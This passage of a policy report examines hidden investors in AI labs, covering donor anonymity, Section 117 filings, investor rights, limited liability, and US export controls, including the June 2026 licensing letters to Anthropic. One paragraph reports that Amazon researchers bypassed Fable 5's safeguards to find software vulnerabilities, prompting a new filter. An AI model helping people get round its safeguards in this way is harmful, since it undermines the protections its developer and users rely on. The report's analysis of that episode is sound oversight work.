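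These objections are weaker when the recipient knows who the donor is and vets them properly, but keeps their name out of the press. If nobody leaks the name, a donor who fears harassment is as well protected as they would be by complete secrecy. But vetting may fail when the people who know the donor's name also want the money, as they did with Epstein's donations to MIT. Separately, some donors, including MIRI's, may hope that anonymity will limit their influence over the recipient.

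### Foreign gifts to American universities

The main US law on foreign gifts to universities is Section 117 of the Higher Education Act of 1965. A university must report gifts and contracts from a single foreign source that total $250,000 or more in a calendar year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 117 of the Higher Education Act* (2026). Universities file these reports with the Department of Education twice a year. For private donors, the statute itself requires universities to report only the total from each country, not the donors' names.

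The Education Department long relied largely on universities' good faith, according to ACTA (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger oversight by university trustees. That has changed under President Trump, whose April 2025 order told the education secretary to work with other agencies to confirm that universities were complying, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The department scheduled a new reporting portal for January 2026 and brought in the State Department in February to help run the system, according to another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026). Ahead of the July deadline, the department warned that missing or inaccurate reports could lead to enforcement action (*Reporting Deadline for Section 117 of the Higher Education Act of 1965*, 2026). It also planned to link transactions by 92 foreign entities to specific universities.

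Section 117 would have done little in the cases above. Epstein was American, so it did not cover his gifts. If he had been a foreigner, his two donations in 2013, of $100,000 and $150,000, would have added up to exactly the reporting threshold. The project involving the Z.ai founders had an average budget of just over $100,000 a year. An American university with no other money from the same source could have received all of it without having to report anything. If a professor joined such a project and the university received no payment, the university would have nothing to report.

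The DETERRENT Act, which the House of Representatives passed in March 2025, would lower the threshold to $50,000 and require universities to report gifts and contracts of any size from certain "countries of concern". A Senate committee held a hearing on foreign influence at universities in March 2026 but had not set a date to vote on the bill, according to Debevoise's *Recent Developments in Requirements for Disclosure of Foreign Funding by Universities* (2026).

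Section 117 covers only accredited institutions that receive federal financial assistance and offer degrees or programmes leading to a degree. MIRI does not award degrees, so it would have had nothing to report under this law even if its $15.6 million had come from abroad. Other independent nonprofits, and companies such as the example lab, would also have nothing to report. Lowering the reporting threshold would not change this, because the law would still apply to the same institutions.

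## What can a hidden backer gain, and who answers for the lab?

Epstein's gifts brought him visits and some influence over hiring at MIT, though no contract promised him either. An investor can negotiate a contract that includes such benefits, so what it receives depends on the contract's terms as well as the size of the investment.

| Gain | What usually delivers it | Does a passive minority stake include it? |
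|---|---|---|
| Profit | The shares themselves, or an agreement to share revenue | Yes |
| Information | Information rights, a board or observer seat, or staff working inside the lab | Some financial information at most |
| Influence over decisions | Votes, a board seat, vetoes or a right to be consulted | A small vote at most |
| Access to models or computing power | A separate licence or cloud-computing contract | No |

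US screening of foreign investment uses similar distinctions to decide which minority stakes it can review.

### What large backers have obtained

The best evidence on such contracts concerns publicly known backers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, draws on internal documents the agency obtained about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion. The documents run only to September 2024, and few investors could demand the same terms, but the terms indicate what a backer might want besides profit.

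**Profit** is the simplest gain. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Such shares rise in value with the company but give no say in how it is run. If the example lab's valuation doubled, L's interest would grow from $378 million to $756 million, even if L learned nothing about the research. The remaining objection is that the profit would enrich an organisation on the Entity List.

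**Information** normally reaches an investor through a clause that obliges the company to send its accounts and budgets. Start-ups often reserve this right for their larger investors. If the example lab granted it to V, V's organiser would receive the reports, and L would see them only if both the organiser and F's manager passed them on. The Chinese clients who invested in Elon Musk's companies through a similar chain got little or no financial information.

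The cloud companies learned much more. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. Companies often gained technical knowledge through staff. One company described employees placed inside the partner firm as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. Another wrote that a partnership would help it learn "the 'art' of refining and reinforcing these types of models", according to the FTC's summary of the study. A hidden backer could hardly send engineers to a lab under its own name, so it would need a cover, such as a contractor it secretly owned.

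**Influence** can come from a board seat, since directors vote on strategy and budgets. A board observer attends meetings but has no vote, so the role provides more information than power. Microsoft had an observer at OpenAI until July 2024 and said it would keep receiving information after giving up the seat. Some investors also negotiate vetoes over particular decisions, such as a sale of the company. With 4.5% of the example lab, V would probably have no veto of its own.

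An investor may have influence without any of these rights. A laboratory with no revenue will soon need more money, and its chief executive will listen to someone who might lead the next funding round. L could make suggestions anonymously through V's organiser, although the chief executive would then have to take the organiser's word that they came from a rich client.

**Access** to the technology usually requires a separate agreement. The FTC found that several partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models and training methods, in some cases with the right to sell products based on it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation." One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Computing power mostly went from the cloud company to the developer.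 The developers agreed to spend billions of dollars on their backers' cloud services, which made it harder to switch suppliers.

A side agreement of this kind doesn't appear on a share register. L could hold its 1.89% through V while a company with no visible connection to V licensed the lab's models. Tracing every share to its owner would not reveal the licence, so an investigator would also have to read the lab's commercial contracts. The FTC had to use its legal powers to learn the terms of agreements between five of the industry's best-known companies.

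### Who pays if the lab causes harm?

The law places most duties on the laboratory as a company, not on the people who finance it. If a laboratory's model causes a disaster, victims can sue the laboratory, but its shareholders have limited liability and can normally lose only what they invested. L could lose no more than its $378 million, however large the damage.

Limited liability is useful because few people would buy shares if doing so put their homes at risk. It becomes a problem when a company could do more harm than it can pay for. Lawyers call such a company **judgment-proof**, because a court's judgment against it is worth little to the victims. A company is **thinly capitalised** if its owners have put in little money relative to the risks it takes. Investors who pay in instalments can keep a laboratory thinly capitalised for years, with only enough cash to last until the next payment.

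Suppose the example lab has $2 billion in cash and saleable equipment, and an accident would cause $20 billion of damage. A precaution that costs $50 million would cut the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5%. The expected benefit to society is 0.005 × $20 billion = $100 million, so the lab should take the precaution. But the lab can pay victims only $2 billion, so its own expected saving is 0.005 × $2 billion = $10 million. If it considers only what it might have to pay, it will skip the precaution.

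Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could plausibly go bankrupt, and their victims would then receive only part of what they were owed. Most of a start-up's value lies in its algorithms, which are hard to sell after a collapse, and its staff, who can leave.

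Trout's figures for company finances date from 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion and he was unsure whether it could raise the money. Anthropic probably could now, with its stock-market listing approaching. His concern now applies better to the neolabs, many of which have no revenue.

Trout cites good evidence for the effect in other industries. Studies of environmental liability found that firms took less care when they could not pay for the damage, and one, on oil and gas drilling, found that compulsory insurance improved matters. Even so, he concludes that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence probably distort AI developers' decisions more than this effect does. His conclusion is somewhat more credible because it contradicts his own earlier work, though he works for an AI insurance company and favours an insurance mandate.

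Part of his reasoning is that the simple model ignores future profits. If the example lab went bankrupt, its owners would lose the whole company, which investors value at $20 billion, not just the $2 billion in assets it could sell quickly. The precaution would then save them an expected $100 million, which makes it worth its cost. For larger disasters, though, the owners would still spend less on prevention than would benefit society. If the damage were $200 billion, society would gain from spending up to $1 billion on the same reduction in risk, but the owners would spend no more than $100 million because they could still lose only $20 billion.

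Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposed a solution borrowed from nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for defined catastrophes, whether or not it was careless, up to a cap well above what it could pay by itself. It would also have to carry insurance. Backers would be as safe from lawsuits as they are now, but victims would have an insurer to collect from.

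Limited liability protects named shareholders as well as anonymous ones, so anonymity matters only in the exceptional cases where claimants can recover money from shareholders. Courts occasionally hold a shareholder liable for a company's debts if it controlled the company and abused the corporate form, and thin capitalisation is one sign of abuse. Creditors can also sometimes recover money that an insolvent company paid to its shareholders. These claims rarely succeed against a passive investor. To bring such a claim against L, the victims would first have to discover that L exists, probably through courts in the Cayman Islands and wherever F is based.

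Anonymity matters more for conflicts of interest. Suppose L also pays a consultant who advises the government on AI rules. If L's stake were public, the consultant would have to explain the connection or stay out of decisions that affect the lab. While the stake is hidden, the consultant may not know there is a conflict.

A hidden backer also avoids public pressure, which can work where no law applies. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon AI contract after thousands of employees protested, which they could do only because they had learned who the customer was. Such pressure can be unfair, particularly to an investor who has no say in the research. But if the example lab's researchers would refuse to work for L, they can't refuse unless they know that L owns part of the lab.

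### Can secrecy protect research from its funders?

Some people argue that anonymity reduces a funder's power. In *Voting with Dollars* (2002), the Yale law professors Bruce Ackerman and Ian Ayres proposed that private donations to American election campaigns should pass through a blind trust. The trust would know who the donors were but would not tell the candidates. It would combine the donations and stagger the payments so that a candidate could not recognise a large gift by its size or date. Anyone could claim to have given, and donors could secretly cancel a gift within a few days, so a candidate would have little reason to reward the claim. Ackerman and Ayres compared this to the secret ballot, which makes votes harder to buy because the buyer cannot check how someone voted.

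A blind trust could work for some gifts to AI research. A nonprofit that assesses AI models could criticise a company more freely if it did not know that the company's founder was one of its donors. The trust would have to vet the donors, because the nonprofit could not. The trust would also need many donors giving similar amounts. No trust could have long disguised a gift as large as MIRI's anonymous cryptocurrency donation of 2021, or the withdrawal of such a gift.

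The donor must also be unable to prove they made the gift. Under a system Chile introduced in 2003, its electoral service passed some donations to candidates without the donors' names. Critics complained that donors could still tell candidates about their gifts, and Chile abolished these donations in 2016.

Investments fail this test more clearly than gifts. The example lab may not know about L today, but L can show the chief executive its statement from F whenever it wants something. A backer who can end the secrecy at any time keeps most of its potential influence. The statement would be convincing because L could not cancel its investment within a few days.

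The Ackerman and Ayres argument therefore supports anonymity only if the laboratory cannot learn the backer's name. The risk of improper influence is greatest when the laboratory knows the name and everyone else does not, as with the Epstein gifts that MIT recorded as anonymous, because the laboratory can then reward the backer without outsiders noticing or objecting. For export controls, though, it helps if the laboratory knows who the backer is. Giving the name to a regulator as well, without publishing it, would keep that advantage and make favours riskier.

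### An Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

The best-documented recent case of hidden money close to decisions on AI exports is an investment in a cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, which President Trump co-owns and his sons help to run. The company sold 49% of its equity to an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle for $500 million. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the deal on 31 January 2026, citing company documents and people familiar with it. A World Liberty spokesperson then confirmed it to Weiss (2026), in *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto*.

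Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), backed the vehicle, Aryam Investment 1. He also chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that wanted advanced American chips. Eric Trump, the president's son, signed the agreement on 16 January 2025, four days before his father's inauguration.

IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* gives the terms as the *Journal* reported them. Of the first $250 million, $187 million went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities linked to a co-founder's family, headed by Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy. Two G42 executives took seats on World Liberty's five-member board, which would have given them information and influence. Aryam had no right to the proceeds of future token sales, the company's only source of revenue at the time. The price therefore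 looks odd for an investor who wanted only profit, although Aryam may have expected the company's later products to succeed.

The public knew none of this while the US government was deciding on the chip exports. In May 2025 Weiss's magazine, *Fortune*, asked Eric Trump whether G42 had backed the company, and he declined to name the investors. That month, negotiators reached a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, 100,000 of them for G42, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business*. In November 2025 the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The *Journal* published its report about ten weeks later.

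World Liberty called any claim that the investment affected chip policy "100% false" and said that neither Trump nor Witkoff had taken part in the deal. The White House said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there were no conflicts of interest. A person familiar with Tahnoon's investment told the *Journal* that nobody had discussed it with Trump during due diligence or afterwards, and that no G42 money was involved. When CBS asked Trump about the foreign investors in November 2026, he said, "I know nothing about it."

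The order of events does not prove that the investment caused the approvals. The UAE had wanted American chips long before the deal, and the administration openly favoured selling them abroad. The Commerce Department also gave Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, the same allowance as G42 at the same time, though World Liberty has no known investors other than its founders and Aryam. The Saudi approval doesn't rule out a favour to the Emirates, but it suggests that a Gulf company could get the chips without such a stake. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee alleged in June 2026 that UAE investments had repeatedly preceded helpful US decisions, but their report did not establish that the decisions were made in return for the investments.

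Trump's statement that he knew nothing amounts to the Ackerman and Ayres defence, because a stake he had not heard of could not have swayed him. But nothing in the arrangement guaranteed his ignorance, since his son had signed the contract and the investors were free to mention it to him. Outsiders had no chance to examine the question in 2025, when an answer might have affected the decisions.

In August 2026 the *Journal* reported that Tahnoon and his co-investors also held 49% of the holding company behind a planned World Liberty bank, according to The Block's *Trump says he knows 'nothing' about UAE-linked investment in his crypto firm* (2026). Federal regulators gave the bank preliminary approval. They required Tahnoon's investment vehicle to sign an unusual agreement not to interfere in the bank's management, according to Minval Politika's *Шейх из Абу-Даби вложился в криптобанк семьи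 Трампа*, a brief Russian-language summary of the *Journal*'s report.

The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun filed the lawsuit and says World Liberty froze tokens he had bought. The owners' citizenship can determine whether a federal court may hear such a case, and World Liberty first listed only Florida, then added the UAE. Sun has asked the court to penalise the company for the omission. IBTimes UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence* gives the hearing date as 10 December 2026. When Democrats take control of the House of Representatives in January 2027, they will be able to demand documents, and the incoming chair of its oversight committee has said he will investigate the Trump family's crypto businesses.

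## When does an investor receive export-controlled AI technology?

Buying shares in an AI laboratory is not an export, even if the buyer is on the Entity List. The buyer pays money and gets a claim on the company's profits, and US export controls restrict neither. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, cover physical goods, software and technology. A laboratory breaks them only if it lets one of these reach a person, place or use that requires a licence it doesn't have. Treasury sanctions go further and generally bar Americans from selling shares, or almost anything else, to people whose property the Treasury has blocked.

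BIS's list of controlled items includes the most advanced AI chips and the technology for designing and making them. Most other American products and know-how fall into a catch-all category called EAR99. A company can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, but it generally needs one to send them to an organisation on the Entity List.

"Technology" in this law means information needed to develop, produce or use an item (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). A chip's circuit design and an engineer's spoken explanation of it both qualify. A balance sheet doesn't, because nobody can build or run anything with it.

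### When a technical briefing becomes an export

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a **deemed export**. That country is the one where the person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident, so a Chinese-born engineer who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. US green card holders and refugees whom the United States has accepted don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

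A company releases technology when it tells a foreign national about the technology or lets them inspect something that reveals it. An investor who walks past racks of AI chips learns nothing about how to make them, but she may receive controlled technology if an engineer shows her the design files for the laboratory's own chip.

Investors usually get financial reports, which might show that a laboratory spent $400 million on chips last quarter and has cash for another 14 months. That information is commercially sensitive but not technology. A technical briefing may or may not include technology. Watching a model answer questions reveals little about how the laboratory built it, but slides on how its engineers redesigned a chip might reveal a lot. A board observer may hear both kinds of information in the same meeting, so the laboratory has to decide beforehand which parts the observer can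 attend.

Two exclusions remove much AI research from these rules. The first covers published information, which is anything the public can get and is free to pass on, such as a journal article, a talk at an open conference or code on a public website. Slides that a laboratory shows investors under a confidentiality agreement are not published, however many investors see them.

The second exclusion is for **fundamental research**. It covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. It also covers unfinished work that the researchers intend to publish. A foreign donor could therefore visit most university AI laboratories and hear about forthcoming papers without the university needing a licence. If the donor's grant included a right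 to suppress the results, the exclusion would no longer apply.

Companies can also use the fundamental-research exclusion, but only for work they intend to publish. A laboratory that keeps its methods secret cannot use either exclusion. More of its research is therefore subject to export controls than an open laboratory's, and outsiders are less likely to notice a violation.

### A control on model weights that BIS never enforced

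A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added some weights to its control list under the classification 4E091. The control applied to the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A summary in the Federal Register describes these models as "advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", where dual-use means that they have both civilian and military uses.

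The control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted chip exports. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Shortly before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS removed 4E091 in a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule focuses on chips, including those that Chinese companies use remotely.

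No published entry on the control list now singles out AI weights. Unpublished weights are presumably classified as EAR99 unless another entry covers them. Under entry 4E091 of the abandoned rule, a laboratory would have needed a licence to send the weights of a very large model to a Cayman Islands fund. It probably doesn't need one now, unless it is dealing with an organisation on the Entity List or the weights are intended for a prohibited use. The recipient's identity therefore matters more now than it would have under that rule.

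### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and defence, would use the results to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models".

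The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Developers could also work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary framework could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

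### The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic

Ten days after the order, the government imposed a licensing requirement anyway, on one company, Anthropic. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defending computer systems. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an **"is informed" letter**, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS had used such letters before, including to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

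Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including deemed exports. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the requirement. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a section of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

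Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. It left its other models running.

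The restrictions ended in two steps. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions and to both their foreign employees and its own, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5. A second letter, dated 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

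The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was minor because several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic did the comparison itself and had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

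Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and said the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Representative Sam Liccardo and three colleagues, two members from each party in total, had already sent a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking whether Commerce had followed the public-notice and interagency steps that the 2018 act sets out for controls on emerging technologies.

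No court answered the question. Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of Fable 5 but dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The episode shows that the government is willing to restrict a model this way but leaves open whether the law allows it.

### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

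People send Fable 5 questions through a website or other software and receive answers, but the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that the industry relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which implies that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

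The June letter instead treated access as a release of the model. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that if giving a foreign national access to a model is like giving them technical knowledge, a deemed export can take place even when the user and the computers are both in the United States. He considers it unsettled whether existing law supports this.

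A laboratory might let an investor try an unreleased model as a courtesy. Under BIS's older view, the investor receives no export unless the model reveals controlled technology. But if the reasoning in the June letter is right, the laboratory could need a licence to demonstrate a model that BIS has restricted, even in its own office.

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, lost its access to Mythos before the letter arrived. It had invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. It was also among the roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing in early June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The White House soon asked Anthropic to cut off the carrier's access, and Anthropic complied without any threat of export controls. SK Telecom earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and had seven employees there, but officials were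 worried about its parent, SK Group, which has large Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that SK Telecom denied having ties to China.

SK Telecom's access came from Glasswing, and no public information suggests that its shares entitled it to the model. Officials could object because they knew both the company and its parent. If the example lab gave V the same access, officials would see a Cayman Islands vehicle and might never find F or L.

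### The "undisclosed-models loophole"

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and sometimes before outsiders know the models exist. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls the resulting gap in oversight the "undisclosed-models loophole". According to AFPI's *Under the Radar*, internal models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

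AFPI argues that neither of the June measures applies to these models. The order's 30-day review applies before a developer shares a model with outside partners, so a developer that plans no release has no obvious reason to start one. The order also lets developers ask whether a model "under development" is covered, but it doesn't specify when, or whether officials would then test the model. The June letter named two models and, judging by the leaked text, none of their successors. Foreign employees could therefore have lost access to Mythos 5 while still using a better model. AFPI cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor in late June and that this successor faced no export controls.

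The institute proposes three ways to close the gap:

- Agencies could interpret the voluntary framework to include internal models, with government access as soon as a model matches or exceeds the company's best on the classified test.
- The President could require leading companies to submit such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies at the same point.
- Companies could report regularly, perhaps every month, on what their best internal models can do, how much computing power they use and where they are vulnerable. This could be voluntary or compulsory.

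The first option is the easiest to adopt, but a company that wants to stay hidden could decline. The second would cover that company, though AFPI doesn't identify a law that would let the President impose the requirement, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims any power to make approval mandatory. Reports under the third option would be less intrusive than access to the models, but they would give the government descriptions of valuable systems and their weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service raised a similar concern about the order, warning that sensitive model details in federal computer systems could attract attackers.

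Kessler told Congress he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models, although he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He called the order the current framework and said BIS had "tools" to limit the spread of models if companies didn't follow it. BIS can use those tools only on models it knows about.

AFPI overstates the problem when it calls undisclosed models "entirely unknown" to the government. Anthropic worked with US officials to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The EAR also apply to unreleased technology, and in one respect more strictly than to released technology, because the exclusion for published information doesn't cover it. The abandoned 4E091 control would also have covered a secret model, because it depended on how much computing power was used to train the model, not on its name or release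 date. But the government lacks a general way to learn that such a model exists and to decide whether it needs a specific control.

The gap is wider for a secretive laboratory with no product. AFPI gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which had never released a model when the institute wrote. Such a laboratory has no launch for officials to delay and no customers to notice an order suspending access. Outside researchers also can't probe its models the way Amazon's researchers probed Fable 5. California requires some developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal models, but the requirement applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it excludes a laboratory with no sales.

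None of AFPI's options would identify a laboratory's investors. A report on the example lab's best model could alert officials to technology worth protecting, but they would still have to discover L by other means.

### What could the example lab share with V?

Neither V's purchase of its 4.5% stake nor L's 1.89% economic interest is an export by the example lab, but later contact between the lab and V could be. For the table, we assume that L's entry on the Entity List covers everything subject to the EAR, as most entries do.

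| What the lab does | Is it an export? | Does the lab need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Sells V the shares | No | No |
| Sends V its accounts | No | No |
| Publishes a research paper online | No | No |
| Emails unpublished training methods to V's organiser in the Cayman Islands | Yes | Usually not, but yes if they are going on to L |
| Shows the design of its own advanced AI chip to a Chinese citizen on V's staff, in California and without a green card | Yes, a deemed export to China | Probably |
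| Lets V's organiser use an unreleased model remotely from the Cayman Islands | Not on BIS's older view | Only if BIS restricts the model, as it did with Anthropic's, and access counts as an export |

Suppose the lab emails the training methods to V. If the organiser keeps them, the lab has probably sent EAR99 technology to a place where it needs no licence. If she forwards them to F, and F's manager forwards them to L, they have reached an organisation on the Entity List. The restriction doesn't automatically extend to F and V while BIS's Affiliates Rule is suspended, but neither may pass the methods to L without a licence.

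The lab could also be liable if it knew where the document was going. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and it can be inferred from a deliberate effort to avoid learning the facts. A lab that suspected V's money came from a listed company and chose not to ask would therefore have a weak defence.

Checking passports before a technical briefing would not solve this. Suppose V sends a US citizen to the lab's office in California. Telling her about the chip is not a deemed export, because that depends on her nationality, not on whose money she manages. If she later describes the design to L's engineers abroad, she makes the export herself, and the lab may never find out.

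The lab can avoid most of these risks by giving V only financial information.

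## How do export controls treat buyers whose owners are hidden?

L is on the Entity List, so the example lab needs a licence to send it any technology subject to US export controls. F and V are not on the list, although L owns 60% of F and F owns 70% of V. The restrictions on a listed company currently barely extend to the companies it owns, so they do little to limit the lab's dealings with F and V. BIS adopted a much broader rule, the Affiliates Rule, in September 2025 but suspended it six weeks later as part of a trade deal with China. In November 2026 it took a different approach, requiring sellers of AI chips to find out who is behind the customers of foreign data centres.

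### When a subsidiary counts as a separate company

BIS applied a "legally distinct" test before the Affiliates Rule and has applied it again during the rule's suspension. A listed company's branch office is part of the same legal person, so the restrictions cover it even if it trades under another name. A separately incorporated subsidiary is its own legal person. The restrictions don't cover it unless BIS lists it by name, even if the listed company owns every share.

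Exporters can easily apply the test by comparing a customer's name with the Consolidated Screening List, a government database that combines several lists of restricted parties. If they find no match, they can usually stop there, but they still need a licence if they know that the customer is a subsidiary that will pass the goods to its listed parent.

It is also easy to evade. A company can set up a subsidiary in days, but BIS has to gather evidence, win a majority vote on a committee of several government departments and publish a new rule before it can list that subsidiary. In its Federal Register explanation of the Affiliates Rule (2025), BIS wrote that listed companies could create new firms to deceive exporters, and that it had spent substantial effort adding such firms to the list one at a time.

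### The Affiliates Rule

Under the Affiliates Rule, a foreign company automatically faces Entity List restrictions if listed companies own at least 50% of it. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's sanctions rules so that exporters could reuse checks they should already be making. It also asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

Stakes held by different listed companies count together. If one owns 30% of a foreign company and another owns 20%, the rule applies, as the National Law Review explains. The two owners don't have to be connected. If the owners face different restrictions, the foreign company faces the stricter ones, even if those apply to the owner with the smaller stake.

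The restrictions also pass down a chain of ownership. Once the rule covers a company, BIS treats that company like a listed owner when it assesses the next one, rather than multiplying the percentages. Suppose a listed company owns 50% of a second company, which owns 50% of a third, which owns 50% of a fourth. The listed company's economic interest in the fourth is only 12.5%, but the rule covers the second, third and fourth companies.

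BIS applies the ownership threshold to each company in the chain and does not multiply the stakes. L's 60% stake in F brings F under the rule, and F's 70% stake in V then brings V under it, even though L's economic interest in V is 42%, which is below the threshold.

| Company | Largest relevant stake | L's economic interest | During the suspension | With the rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
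| F | L owns 60% | 60% | Not restricted | Restricted |
| V | F owns 70% | 42% | Not restricted | Restricted |
| The example lab | V owns 4.5% | 1.89% | Not restricted | Not restricted |

The rule does not cover the lab, because V's stake is far below 50% and the rule applies only to foreign companies. Even if V owned the whole lab, the rule would not require an American supplier to get a licence to sell it chips for use in California. The usual licensing requirements would still apply to the lab's own exports.

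The rule would, however, require the lab to get a licence before emailing unpublished training methods to V's organiser, even if she never forwarded them to L.

An owner can avoid a hard threshold by reducing its stake. If L cut its stake in F from 60% to 49%, its economic interest in V would fall only from 42% to 34.3%, but the rule would no longer cover either company automatically. Because the rule depends on ownership, not control, this would be true even if L could still choose F's manager or had enough votes to decide what F does. BIS tells exporters to treat a large minority stake or shared board members as a red flag, a warning sign that they should investigate before going ahead. BIS can also list a company by name when the stake is below 50%.

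### What if the exporter cannot find the owner?

BIS wrote that the rule creates "an affirmative duty to determine the ownership of other parties to the transaction". BIS can penalise a company that breaks the rule unknowingly, a standard lawyers call strict liability.

Red Flag 29, a new entry in BIS's guidance, applies when an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a foreign customer but can't determine how much. The exporter then has to find the percentage, apply for a licence or identify an exception that covers the sale. An application must name the listed owner, describe the exporter's investigation and explain why it failed. If BIS finds that the stake is below 50%, it returns the application because no licence is necessary.

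This procedure wouldn't help the example lab, which has never heard of L. The lab knows of no listed owner to name on the form and has no reason to think that Red Flag 29 applies. It would still break the rule if it sent V the training methods.

Strict liability gives the lab a reason to ask about ownership while V still wants something from the lab. V can press F for an answer more easily than the lab can, and F can more easily press L. But the rule could punish the lab for missing a fact that F's manager has promised to keep secret. BIS acknowledged that exporters may find little public information about privately held companies and pointed to commercial databases that calculate ownership. Such a database might well miss L, because it can't show a stake that appears in no register or filing.

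The National Law Review advises exporters to include ownership terms in their contracts. A customer can confirm who owns it, promise to report changes and let the supplier hold a shipment while the supplier checks. The example lab could ask V for the same terms before any technical briefing. V's organiser could still give a false answer, or unknowingly repeat one from F, but the lab would have a record that it asked.

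BIS estimated that suspending the rule would avoid about 245 licence applications a year, so it apparently expected the rule to add about that many. That is a small number for a rule that applies to every exporter. BIS presumably expected most exporters to find no listed owner, or to abandon the sale if they found one.

### Suspended until January 2027

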